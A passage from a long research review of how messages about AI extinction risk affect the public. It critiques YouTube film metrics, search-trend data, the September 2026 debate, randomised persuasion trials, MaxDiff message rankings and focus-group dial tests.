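| Average share of the film watched | 29% | 35% |
| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
| Comments | 35,000 | 14,500 |
| New subscribers | 197,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | $160,000 | $174,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

Both films have gained viewers since, and the second has passed 3 million views.

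Each view is one play of a film, so a person who watches twice counts twice and a family watching together counts once. Dividing hours watched by views gives an average of a little over nine minutes per view for each film, far longer than most people spend on a post.

The average share watched does not show how many viewers finished the film. An average of 29% could mean that everyone left after 29% of the film, or that a fifth of viewers watched to the end and the rest left after about 11%. The difference matters because the team credits some of the first film's success to its emotional ending, which nobody would have seen in the first case and a fifth of viewers would have seen in the second.

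Cost per hour depends almost entirely on popularity. If the first film had drawn 50,000 views, the most the team had hoped for, an hour of viewing would have cost about $20 instead of $0.11. The measure also counts an hour watched by someone who already works on AI safety the same as an hour watched by someone who has never heard of it. 80,000 Hours announced the film in a newsletter to 500,000 people, many of whom presumably knew the subject. The topic itself also attracts viewers. A BBC World Service video about the same scenario was unusually successful too.

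Likes and comments reflect opinion more closely, but few viewers leave them. Likes made up 97.3% of the likes and dislikes on the first film, but the two combined equaled only about 4% of views. Many commenters praised the production and the presenter. Others called the film alarmist or speculative, or objected that language models are just "prediction tools" that can't become superintelligent. Viewers can like the production but reject the argument, or be persuaded without leaving a like or comment.

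So a film could do well on every measure in the table without changing anybody's mind. A reader who works in animal advocacy, where people also make many documentaries without clear evidence that the films work, asked what the team was trying to achieve. ChanaMessinger replied that the team had not yet settled on a final measure of success, and called this its biggest open question.

### Searches

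Searching for a topic takes more initiative than watching a video YouTube recommended, and because searches are private, people have less reason to hide an embarrassing worry. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement on extinction, the pause letter and the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers take this as evidence that the public responds to stories of present harm but not to warnings of extinction.

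The inference is weaker than it looks. Google Trends, the usual source of such data, reports a term's share of all searches, not the number of searches, and scales it so that the highest point on the chart is 100. If one term peaks at 400,000 searches a day, another on the same chart that doubles from 2,000 to 4,000 will hardly rise above zero. People may also search for the same thing in other words. Someone alarmed by a resignation at Anthropic would probably type the researcher's name or "will AI kill us", or ask a chatbot, which Google Trends doesn't cover.

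Some changes in the data have no obvious link to public interest. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. One suggested cause was a European Commission consultation on high-risk AI, but that seems unlikely to have interested many people, and the dates don't quite fit. News usually produces a spike that fades, so this abrupt start and stop may have more to do with automated searches or with how Google compiles the figures.

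September 2026 would be a much better test of Trippenbach and colleagues' claim than anything in 2025, because far more people saw a warning about extinction then. But no published series of search data seems to extend that far.

### The argument of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's post appeared on 8 September, and Forlini put it at more than 150 million views two days later. Lichtenberg compares it with a similar resignation from Anthropic in February, when Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" reached about 1 million. He thinks anger about data centres had made the audience more receptive by September. He also describes an information cascade, in which people copy those who have already endorsed a claim instead of weighing it themselves, so agreement looks wider than it is. Lichtenberg treats views as separate accounts when he writes that "over 100 million accounts on X" were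 signalling a change in what politicians can safely say. Many of those views must have come from the same accounts, and from people who thought Coxon was wrong.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon in a post and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios reported that people widely took this as either a blunder or "fear marketing" before the company sold shares to the public. *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (Tenbarge, 2026) described a campaign by billionaires to profit from panic, and Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else. The charge of fear marketing fits Hubinger's post rather badly, because he also said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence, an admission unlikely to attract investors.

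Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thinks the people warning about AI are sincere and sees their sincerity as the problem. He accepts that anxiety about AI is rational but calls the ten days of argument after Coxon's post "absurd and irresponsible". In his view, AI researchers live in an echo chamber, amplify anything that seems to confirm their fears, and frighten millions of people who are too busy with jobs and families to notice the pattern. He recalls that in 2019 Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI thought GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, was too dangerous to release. He also argues that biological weapons are hard to make, that launching nuclear missiles requires several people, and that banks keep backups offline.

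The false alarm over GPT-2 is a good reason to discount later warnings somewhat. The practical obstacles are a weaker reason. They would make particular attacks difficult today, but Coxon and Hubinger are worried about systems far more capable than any now in use.

Opponents of AI also complained. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) objects that journalists repeated figures such as 10% and 20% without asking for evidence. He fears that inflated claims will make people suspicious of warnings about everyday harms such as copyright theft. On the political right, The Daily Wire called the episode "hysteria" that benefits only a few people. The critics come from different camps, and some want much tougher action against AI companies.

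The main reply is that people learned something from the argument that they had a right to know. The writer Andrew Doyle was perhaps most surprised by how few people had already heard the warnings, even though Hinton and others had been giving them for years. The Existential Risk Observatory's August survey only weakly supports his impression, because the two thirds of respondents who did not name AI may still have heard of the risk.

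Doyle and Sharp could both be right, because the same post can inform one reader and needlessly frighten another. The polls taken that month can't show how often each happened.

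## Randomised experiments: do messages about AI risk change beliefs and policy views?

Reading about the dangers of AI for a few minutes makes people rate those dangers higher, at least when they are asked immediately afterwards. It usually also raises support for regulation, but by much less, and it has little measurable effect on whether people take action. In one large trial, researchers surveyed some participants again about two months later and found no remaining effect on their policy views.

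Many of the trials tested messages about jobs, energy use or surveillance rather than advanced AI. Nearly all the fieldwork took place between 2023 and 2025, so participants had heard less about advanced AI than people have since the warnings of September 2026.

### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

A master's student at Oxford ran the trial that comes closest to what AI safety campaigners do. The student randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read one article. All three articles explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear article covered only these risks. The hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

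Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The fear article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among readers of the fear article, 9% gave the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share giving the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. If each group had about 300 people, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in highest ratings runs from roughly 3 to 11 percentage points, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

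The student also asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three groups of readers supported it more than the control group did. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles could easily be due to chance. The fear article had the strongest effect on views about a six-month pause in some AI development.

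According to the student's analysis, fear increased support for both policies, but the hope article had an advantage on regulation because its readers were more confident that regulation would work and found their article more credible than readers of the fear article found theirs. This explanation is less secure than the comparisons between groups, because the student randomly assigned the articles but not the feelings they produced. Participants who reported more fear tended to favour a pause, but an anxious person might be both more easily frightened by an article and more cautious about new technology in general.

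The student tested each emotion with a single article and wrote all three. Any apparent effect of emotion could therefore come from other differences between the articles, such as the fear article being more vivid or the hope article being better argued. Testing several articles for each emotion, by different writers, would separate these effects. The student also acknowledged that this was a first study, done in one summer, with too many outcomes, no firm hypotheses and a somewhat untidy statistical analysis.

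### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons recruited through Prolific. One group saw five headlines about existential risk, each with its opening lines. Other groups saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and the control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

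The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if AI headlines had no effect, three or four of 69 tests would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. Both increases remained statistically significant after the adjustment, but a rise of 0.31 points on a ten-point version of the same question did not.

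Seeing headlines about existential risk did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had seen these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower (out of ten), just short of statistical significance after adjustment. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no change. Participants in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen.

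This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more fear of extinction means less concern about bias. However, part of the critics' argument is about institutions. A participant can rate both dangers as serious, but a legislative committee with time for one AI bill has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs after people spent a minute or two reading headlines, so their results are weak evidence about how editors and legislators use limited space and time.

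The first experiment's question also combined two ideas, as the researchers recognised, by asking how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. Someone might come to think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without thinking that it will, so the clearest result of the three experiments does not strictly show that people came to see a catastrophe as more likely.

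### Short and long messages

The size of the effect seems to depend on how much people read. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an earlier American experiment, the alarming message was a single sentence mentioning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a sentence about AI improving lives and 58% of those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

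In May 2024, a team at Georgia State University showed mock news articles of about 400 words to members of an American online panel. The negative article covered surveillance, unfeeling robots, errors and pupils who no longer learn to write. Afterwards, participants said what effect they expected AI to have on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life. On a seven-point scale, readers of the negative article were 0.80 points more pessimistic than the control group. A positive article covering the same subjects made people 0.40 points more optimistic. The negative article also reduced support for developing AI by 0.67 points and trust in science to solve problems by 0.22.

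The comparison suggests that longer messages have more effect, but doesn't prove it, because the Georgia article differed from the single sentence in its arguments as well as its length. The researchers also couldn't tell which of the article's many arguments had worked.

A flaw in how the Georgia trial excluded participants may also have distorted its results. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The control group ended up with 1,330 people, while the positive and negative groups had 829 and 877. If the groups were equal in size at the start, the researchers lost more than a third of the readers. Those who remained may already have had different views of AI from those who were removed.

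People with more settled opinions may be harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading texts on AI safety, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Early tests without a control group

The first tests of extinction warnings produced some of the largest reported effects, largely because of how they were designed. In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 500 American and Dutch participants for ten surveys of 50 people. Each survey used a different news article or video and asked the same questions before and after it. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. About 40% added AI to their list of possible causes of extinction or moved it higher.

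In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. The average estimate rose by 11 points among readers of Yudkowsky's article in TIME and by about 4 points among readers of a Fox News article. The Observatory's series on awareness begins with the answers participants in these two rounds gave before seeing any of the items.

These before-and-after answers probably overstate the effect. Apart from any demand effect, participants may have written "AI" because it was the last thing they had read about, and answering the question once may have led some to change their answer a few minutes later even if they hadn't read an article. The Observatory had no control group, so it could not measure how much of the change came from these causes.

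The 40% figure has another problem, because the Observatory counted people who moved AI up their list and ignored those who moved it down. Suppose 50 people read about gardening and then answer again. Ten happen to place AI higher, ten place it lower and 30 don't change. The Observatory's method would record greater awareness in 20%, although nothing had changed on average.

The average estimates don't have this fault, but in a group of 50, one person going from 0% to 100% raises the average by two points. The Observatory suspected that a few large jumps caused the rises for CNN and Fox News, where the median moved much less.

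The Observatory also noticed that items from trusted outlets seemed to work better. An article in The Economist raised awareness among 52% of the people who read it, compared with about 30% for the Fox News items. But with 50 people per item, that 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the items differed in more than their source. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, isolated the effect of the source by randomly attributing the same messages to a scientist or a journalist. The source made almost no difference, though distrust of a particular broadcaster may matter more than a messenger's profession.

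Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* asked 100 people whether a short text had changed their views, without measuring those views beforehand. Of the participants, 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 81% said it had made them more supportive of federal regulation. Asking this way encourages people to give the answer they think the researcher wants (a demand effect). Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", so someone choosing at random would report greater concern 60% of the time. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family.

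Wilson assigned four texts to readers at random, so the comparison between them is fair. A story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest and an explanation of how AI might pursue its goals too literally scored lowest, but with about 25 readers per text, the differences could have been due to chance. Researchers still use the before-and-after method, for example in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey at a Harvard book talk.

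### From belief to policy

Messages have changed policy attitudes less than they have changed beliefs. In the Georgia trial, the negative article made people 0.80 points more pessimistic about AI's effects but raised the importance they gave to federal regulation by only 0.21 points, on scales of the same length. The positive article made people more optimistic without reducing their support for regulation.

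Brodeur and colleagues found an even larger gap. They told some of their 2,142 American participants that AI's energy use rivals that of whole countries, and others that AI reduces energy use. The negative message lowered people's rating of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points on a scale from –100 to 100. It increased support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5 points. The researchers had predicted the direction and used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.027. The more common two-sided test would give 0.054, just above the usual threshold.

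Warnings about jobs have had mixed results. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a trial by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who told Americans in March 2024 that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. Taken separately, only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than the nearer ones. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) combines the three forecast groups and reports that, among all 2,440 participants, the forecasts increased concern about unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

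*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, which found a clearer effect on policy views. In October and early November 2024, the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Most read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictional politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. This statement raised the share of people who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64% in the control group. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

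| Trial | Negative message | Change in beliefs or arguments | Change in policy attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia State University | Article on AI's risks to daily life | More pessimistic about AI's effects, by 13% of the scale | Regulation more important, by 3.5% of the scale |
| Brodeur and colleagues | AI uses a great deal of energy | More pessimistic about AI and the environment, by 15% of the scale | More support for environmental regulation, by 3% of the scale |
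| Battiston and colleagues | AI and automation will cost jobs | 12 points more likely to mention job losses | 7 points more likely to want intervention |
| Menon and Zhang, in UC Merced | AI could replace workers by a given year | More concerned about unemployment | No detectable change |

The gap exists partly because many people already support regulation. In the control group of the energy trial, average support was about 42 on the scale from –100 to 100, so most of the people a message might persuade probably agreed already. Messages today would have even less room to raise support for a proposal as popular as independent safety standards.

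A second reason is that the message may not imply a particular policy. When Brodeur and colleagues told people that AI makes buildings more efficient, support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling rose by 15 points, compared with a 21-point improvement in their view of AI's effect on the environment. The subsidy followed directly from the message. It is much less obvious which law follows from an article about losing control of superintelligence, so readers may accept the danger and still have no opinion about licensing or a treaty.

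The answers to more specific questions in Battiston and colleagues' trial also show why small changes are easy to overinterpret. Participants could tick as many of nine policies as they liked. All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, with weaker signs of an increase for education and for restraining large technology companies. But an argument that AI will create jobs gives people no obvious reason to want higher unemployment benefits. Participants may simply tick more boxes after being prompted to think about AI, and the trial can't rule this out because its control group read nothing.

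### Frightening people and offering a remedy

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, but mostly in health campaigns, so their findings apply to AI only by analogy. *Appealing to Fear*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined 248 samples with about 27,000 people. Compared with other messages or none, frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If half of the comparison group held an attitude strongly, about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message would hold it that strongly.

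The effect was larger when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger and that doing so would work. Psychologists call this belief efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired, which is evidence against the common claim that frightening people makes them give up. The Oxford results fit this quite well, since fear raised perceived risk and support for a pause, while the belief that regulation would work seemed to matter most for supporting regulation.

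A sense of efficacy is harder to provide for AI than for a disease. A leaflet about measles can offer the reader a vaccination, which protects them whatever anyone else does. A reader who is afraid of superintelligence has to believe that a law would work, that politicians might pass it and that their own letter would make this more likely. The Oxford student measured only whether people believed regulation would work, but someone could be convinced that an international treaty would prevent a catastrophe and also that no government will sign one.

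Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that frightening messages worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones. If that holds for AI, a frightening film is more likely to get people to write to a representative once than to stay in a campaign group for years. No trial seems to have compared these two outcomes.

The Oxford articles varied the amount of danger and hope together, so they did not test the role of efficacy directly. To do that, researchers could give everybody the same frightening article and randomly add one of two endings. One would describe a workable safety law and how earlier campaigns had won similar laws, and the other would give neutral information of the same length. Because both versions would describe the same danger, any difference in support for the law would have to come from the ending.

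### Signing, talking and other action

Participants in the Oxford trial also said how likely they were to look for more information about AI risk and to start a conversation about it in the next six months. Both the fear and the hope articles slightly increased these intentions. People who felt stronger emotions of either kind were more likely to say they would act. Nobody checked whether they did, and people can easily say they will do something without doing it.

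Battiston and colleagues came closer to measuring action by putting three real petitions on Change.org, one for each of their politician's positions. About 43% of participants said they would sign one, but only around 3% did, roughly a fourteenth as many. Some may have lost interest because the polling company insisted on putting the link on the last screen of the survey, and others may not have wanted to sign in public.

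The pessimistic statement, which had increased demand for intervention the most, had no significant effect on willingness to sign any petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced it by 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to mobilise, but this is based on those two statements, and they found no evidence that a warning about jobs puts people off signing. They couldn't link signatures on Change.org to the statement each person had read, so all these effects are on what people said they would do.

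Messages can also affect what people say they will do as consumers. After reading about AI's energy use, participants in the trial by Brodeur and colleagues said they were less likely to use AI in future, but they were no less interested in an AI-enabled thermostat. Here too, participants only stated their intentions.

Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial at Cornell University. They planned to show each of 1,500 people one of three short videos in June 2026. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the control video explains the Coase theorem, a result in economics about bargaining. The trial includes a real decision about whether to opt in to an offer of training in new skills. The registration gives no results.

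Two details of the Cornell design would improve trials of messages about extinction. The control group also watches a video, so every participant gets a short economics lesson. Bottan and Preuss also planned to introduce some questions with the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools" for a random half of participants. This should show how much of any effect comes from the video's argument and how much from being reminded of AI. The videos are about labour economics, so the results won't show the effect of a warning about catastrophe.

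### How long the effects last

Political scientists have found that the effects of some messages fade within days, while others last for at least a month. In 2006, a governor's re-election campaign let Alan Gerber and colleagues choose at random when its television advertisements would start in different parts of the state. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011), they report strong effects on voting intentions that soon disappeared. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock and colleagues report that reading a single opinion article moved people's policy attitudes by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and that an effect was still detectable a month later.

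The difference may be that an advertisement mostly reminds people of a candidate, so its effect ends when they forget it. An article gives readers reasons they can remember, and they may keep the opinion they formed even after forgetting the article itself. An essay about AI risk is more like an opinion article than a 30-second advertisement, so its effects might last. This is only an analogy, and most AI trials have measured opinions within minutes of the message, which is too soon to show whether the effects last.

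King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an exception, an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 American online workers. Early in 2023, they paid the workers to rate the tone of eight expert comments. Some workers read mostly positive predictions about AI, some read mostly negative ones, and others read comments about fashion. Four to seven days later, the workers received an invitation to what looked like an unrelated survey from a different employer. It asked whether algorithms should replace officials in making various government decisions.

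The comments still had an effect. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read the positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read the negative comments were 8 points less likely. Most people firmly opposed using AI for decisions such as granting parole, and the comments made little difference to those views. Workers who had been sceptical of AI became more favourable after reading about its benefits, so people did not just accept information that fitted their existing views.

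This is the best protection against demand effects in any of the AI trials, because participants had no obvious reason to connect the survey with the comments. The study also suggests that information can affect views more than experience does. Margalit and Raviv told some workers that an algorithm had assigned them their task, which made them less satisfied and less careful but did not change their views on AI in government. However, a week is a short follow-up, and whether an algorithm should choose where to put street lights is a very different question from whether AI might cause human extinction.

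Battiston and colleagues waited longer, about two months, before questioning 2,991 of their participants again in December 2024 and January 2025. The four groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or their support for any particular policy. The researchers point out that Donald Trump was elected and the German government collapsed between the two surveys. These events affected every group alike, but they may have made participants forget the few paragraphs they had read from a fictional politician.

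The second survey could have missed a modest lasting effect. If the 2,991 people were split evenly among the four groups, the margin of error for the difference between any two groups was about five percentage points. The researchers would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect if all of it had lasted, but most likely not if only half had. The Existential Risk Observatory assumed, based on earlier research, that half of such an effect tends to last.

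In the follow-up survey, about half of respondents said they had become politically active on AI and automation or would do so, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. This figure combines past and intended activity. It also covers everyone in the follow-up, so it doesn't show that the statements caused any of that activity.

Finding out whether a warning about extinction has a lasting effect would be expensive. Suppose an article raises support for a pause from 50% to 55%, and half of that effect remains a month later. To have an 80% chance of detecting the remaining 2.5 points, researchers would need more than 6,000 people in each group to answer the second survey, and would have to recruit more at the start because some would drop out. Campaigns also repeat their messages, while participants in these trials generally saw theirs once. Ten short films over a year could have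 a larger effect than one, or people could stop paying attention after the first few.

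## Message rankings and focus groups: which concerns persuade people to act

In October 2025, researchers asked Americans which messages about AI would make them act. Warnings about jobs and children ranked highest, and warnings about extinction ranked lowest. This result is central to a dispute over which concerns advocates should raise first. Research from 2026 suggests that people find catastrophe more believable when they hear about a real incident, and that many support specific safety rules whether or not they fear one.

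### Whether to lead with extinction

In *AI in on the march*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) describe a small movement divided between people who campaign on immediate harms and people who campaign on extinction. The division is partly over which danger is greater, but even advocates who agree that extinction matters most disagree about whether to mention it first.

In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post, a technology entrepreneur argues for starting with present harms. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London that February, drew about 300 people. Around the same time, a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The entrepreneur thinks lobbyists usually win while an issue is technical and obscure, and that politicians resist them only when voters care. The comparison exaggerates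 the difference, since signing a petition is much easier than marching and the residents were opposing a specific building.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain how a campaign about present harms might also reduce the risk of extinction. If suicides linked to chatbots push legislators to act, the resulting law could require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help against more dangerous systems. The forum post cites a British precedent, the death of Molly Russell, which a coroner partly attributed to online content. Her death led to an Online Safety Act much broader than the original complaint, and the government has since extended it to chatbots. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* makes a similar point about climate campaigners, who made a global problem tangible by linking it to traffic pollution. Trippenbach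 and colleagues concede that this "spillover" may not happen, because politicians could stop at age limits for chatbots, which might satisfy parents but would do nothing about superintelligence.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gives the opposite advice in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so plainly, because listeners notice embarrassment and take the belief less seriously. He recalls a dinner where he urged other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iranians make nuclear material, but the official was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

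Soares also argues that cautious messages can arouse suspicion. SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. He thinks politicians took the bill for an attempt to protect large companies from competition, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. A friend who helped draft it thought a slightly weaker bill might have become law, and Soares accepts that the outcome fits both explanations. Later events slightly support the friend's view, because California passed a weaker law on advanced AI in 2025 and New York and Illinois have since passed their own, but opinion about AI had also changed by then.

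His main evidence is the praise the book received before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public. The praise is reasonable evidence that a blunt argument doesn't repel influential people, but weak evidence about voters. One reader agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it was a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't see it that way.

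A forum member who spent about a year at PauseAI also came to favour leading with extinction risk. They had expected people who joined for other reasons to start caring about extinction too, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. But when the organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. PauseAI also ran a few media campaigns about copyright, which got little attention. The forum member isn't sure why these attempts failed, and another group might have done better.

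### How the MaxDiff test worked

Trippenbach and colleagues compared the two approaches using MaxDiff, in which people repeatedly pick the most and least compelling of a few messages. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans from five online panels. They had written three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The 18 messages were similar in length, so that no theme would rank higher just because its messages were shorter.

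Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about three times. A message's score depends on how often people picked it as most compelling and as least compelling, and a score of zero means the two roughly balanced.

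Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by messages about children and weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk had the lowest average score, below inequality and mental health. It ranked last or second last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34.

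Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance alone is unlikely to explain large gaps between messages. The ranking of themes is less secure because each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, was so unpopular that it greatly lowered the theme's average, which was zero without it. Another writer might have produced better messages about extinction or worse ones about jobs.

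The themes also overlap. Shammas describes parents in September 2026 who feared that AI could end humanity before their children grew up. A message about that fear would fit both the second-ranked and last-ranked themes.

### Why the lowest-ranked message can still persuade

MaxDiff measures which messages people prefer to others, but not whether any of them changes minds. In an invented example, 100 people compare four messages. Researchers then show each message by itself to a separate, randomly chosen group and ask whether they support a safety law. In a control group that sees no message, 50% support it.

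| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Difference | Support for the law after this message alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 | 51% |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 | 54% |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | –10 | 53% |
| Extinction | 10 | 55 | –45 | 56% |

A MaxDiff test can't show which message is most persuasive, because it has no control group and doesn't ask about support for a law. For example, an extinction message could rank last by a wide margin yet raise support by six points, more than any other message. A jobs message could rank first but raise support by only one point, perhaps because nearly everyone has already heard it and made up their mind. The most popular message might also be the most persuasive, but the ranking alone can't establish that.

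People may also support two causes almost equally even if they would consistently rank one above the other. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a February survey that gave 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements. In the survey, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The institute campaigns for such a prohibition, and people can agree with a policy without finding a message about it compelling. Still, the four-point gap suggests that a concern can rank below child safety and remain very popular.

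The MaxDiff test also has a weakness in that respondents had to judge what would make them act. People are poor at this, as the gap between promised and actual signatures in the trial by Battiston and colleagues showed. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe also cast doubt on the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely linked the threat of job losses with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

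The researchers were interested in mobilisation from the start. Two of the four worked for the Seismic Foundation, which was looking for groups likely to take civic action on AI and themes that would engage them. For that purpose, a message that gets a few people to write to Congress is better than one that makes many people slightly more worried. But an advocate who mainly wants the public to understand the danger could reasonably prefer the message that worries more people.

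### Trials that measured action

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, wanted to know how to turn concern about AI into participation. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described a plan to test different harms on separate groups and see whether people would sign a petition. In March 2026, the organisation ran a trial with 3,467 British adults. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14, according to a forum post about using extinction as a first sentence.

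This trial is better evidence than the MaxDiff ranking because it was randomised. But the index only compares the harms with one another, so even the extinction message may have made some people more willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that overall figure doesn't show which harm prompted them. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, though people who are easily angered may also be more willing to sign petitions.

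The winning theme in Britain, data centres, was not among the six that Trippenbach and colleagues tested in America. A ranking only compares the messages that researchers include, so "jobs and children" might not have won the American test if it had included data centres.

Climate researchers have run a much larger trial of this kind. The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) reports that they randomly assigned 31,324 Americans to exercises based on 17 approaches and measured which led to collective action. Each approach had roughly 1,800 participants, while the whole MaxDiff test had 1,063. Rankings cost less, which helps explain why campaigners use them.

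Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools survey experiments on more than 1,000 social media videos. Populist videos about AI increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics. The firm's example warns that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then promises displaced workers a new job, health care and protection from losing their homes. The experiments measured support for a party, so they don't show whether viewers became more supportive of regulating AI. The promises may also have had more effect than the warning. The same research ranked AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance, though it had risen more than any other issue over the past year.

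Some critics object to choosing messages by how well they test. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public* discusses a large British message test, probably Social Change Lab's, and predicts a flood of messages about warfare and the environment because these work better than messages about extinction. Advocates can reply that an effective message may also be true. But the objection still applies to someone who mainly fears extinction and talks about water use because it tested well. Soares warns that listeners can often tell when someone does this.

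### The Engagious dial tests

In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script, up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. Researchers plot the average rating against the script to see which passages the audience liked or disliked. When the test is part of a focus group, a moderator can then ask people why they reacted that way.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of dial tests with conservative and liberal men and women, in late July and mid-August 2026. The firm expected that a script would have to start with people's present concerns before it could persuade them to worry about catastrophe. The July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives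 did not.

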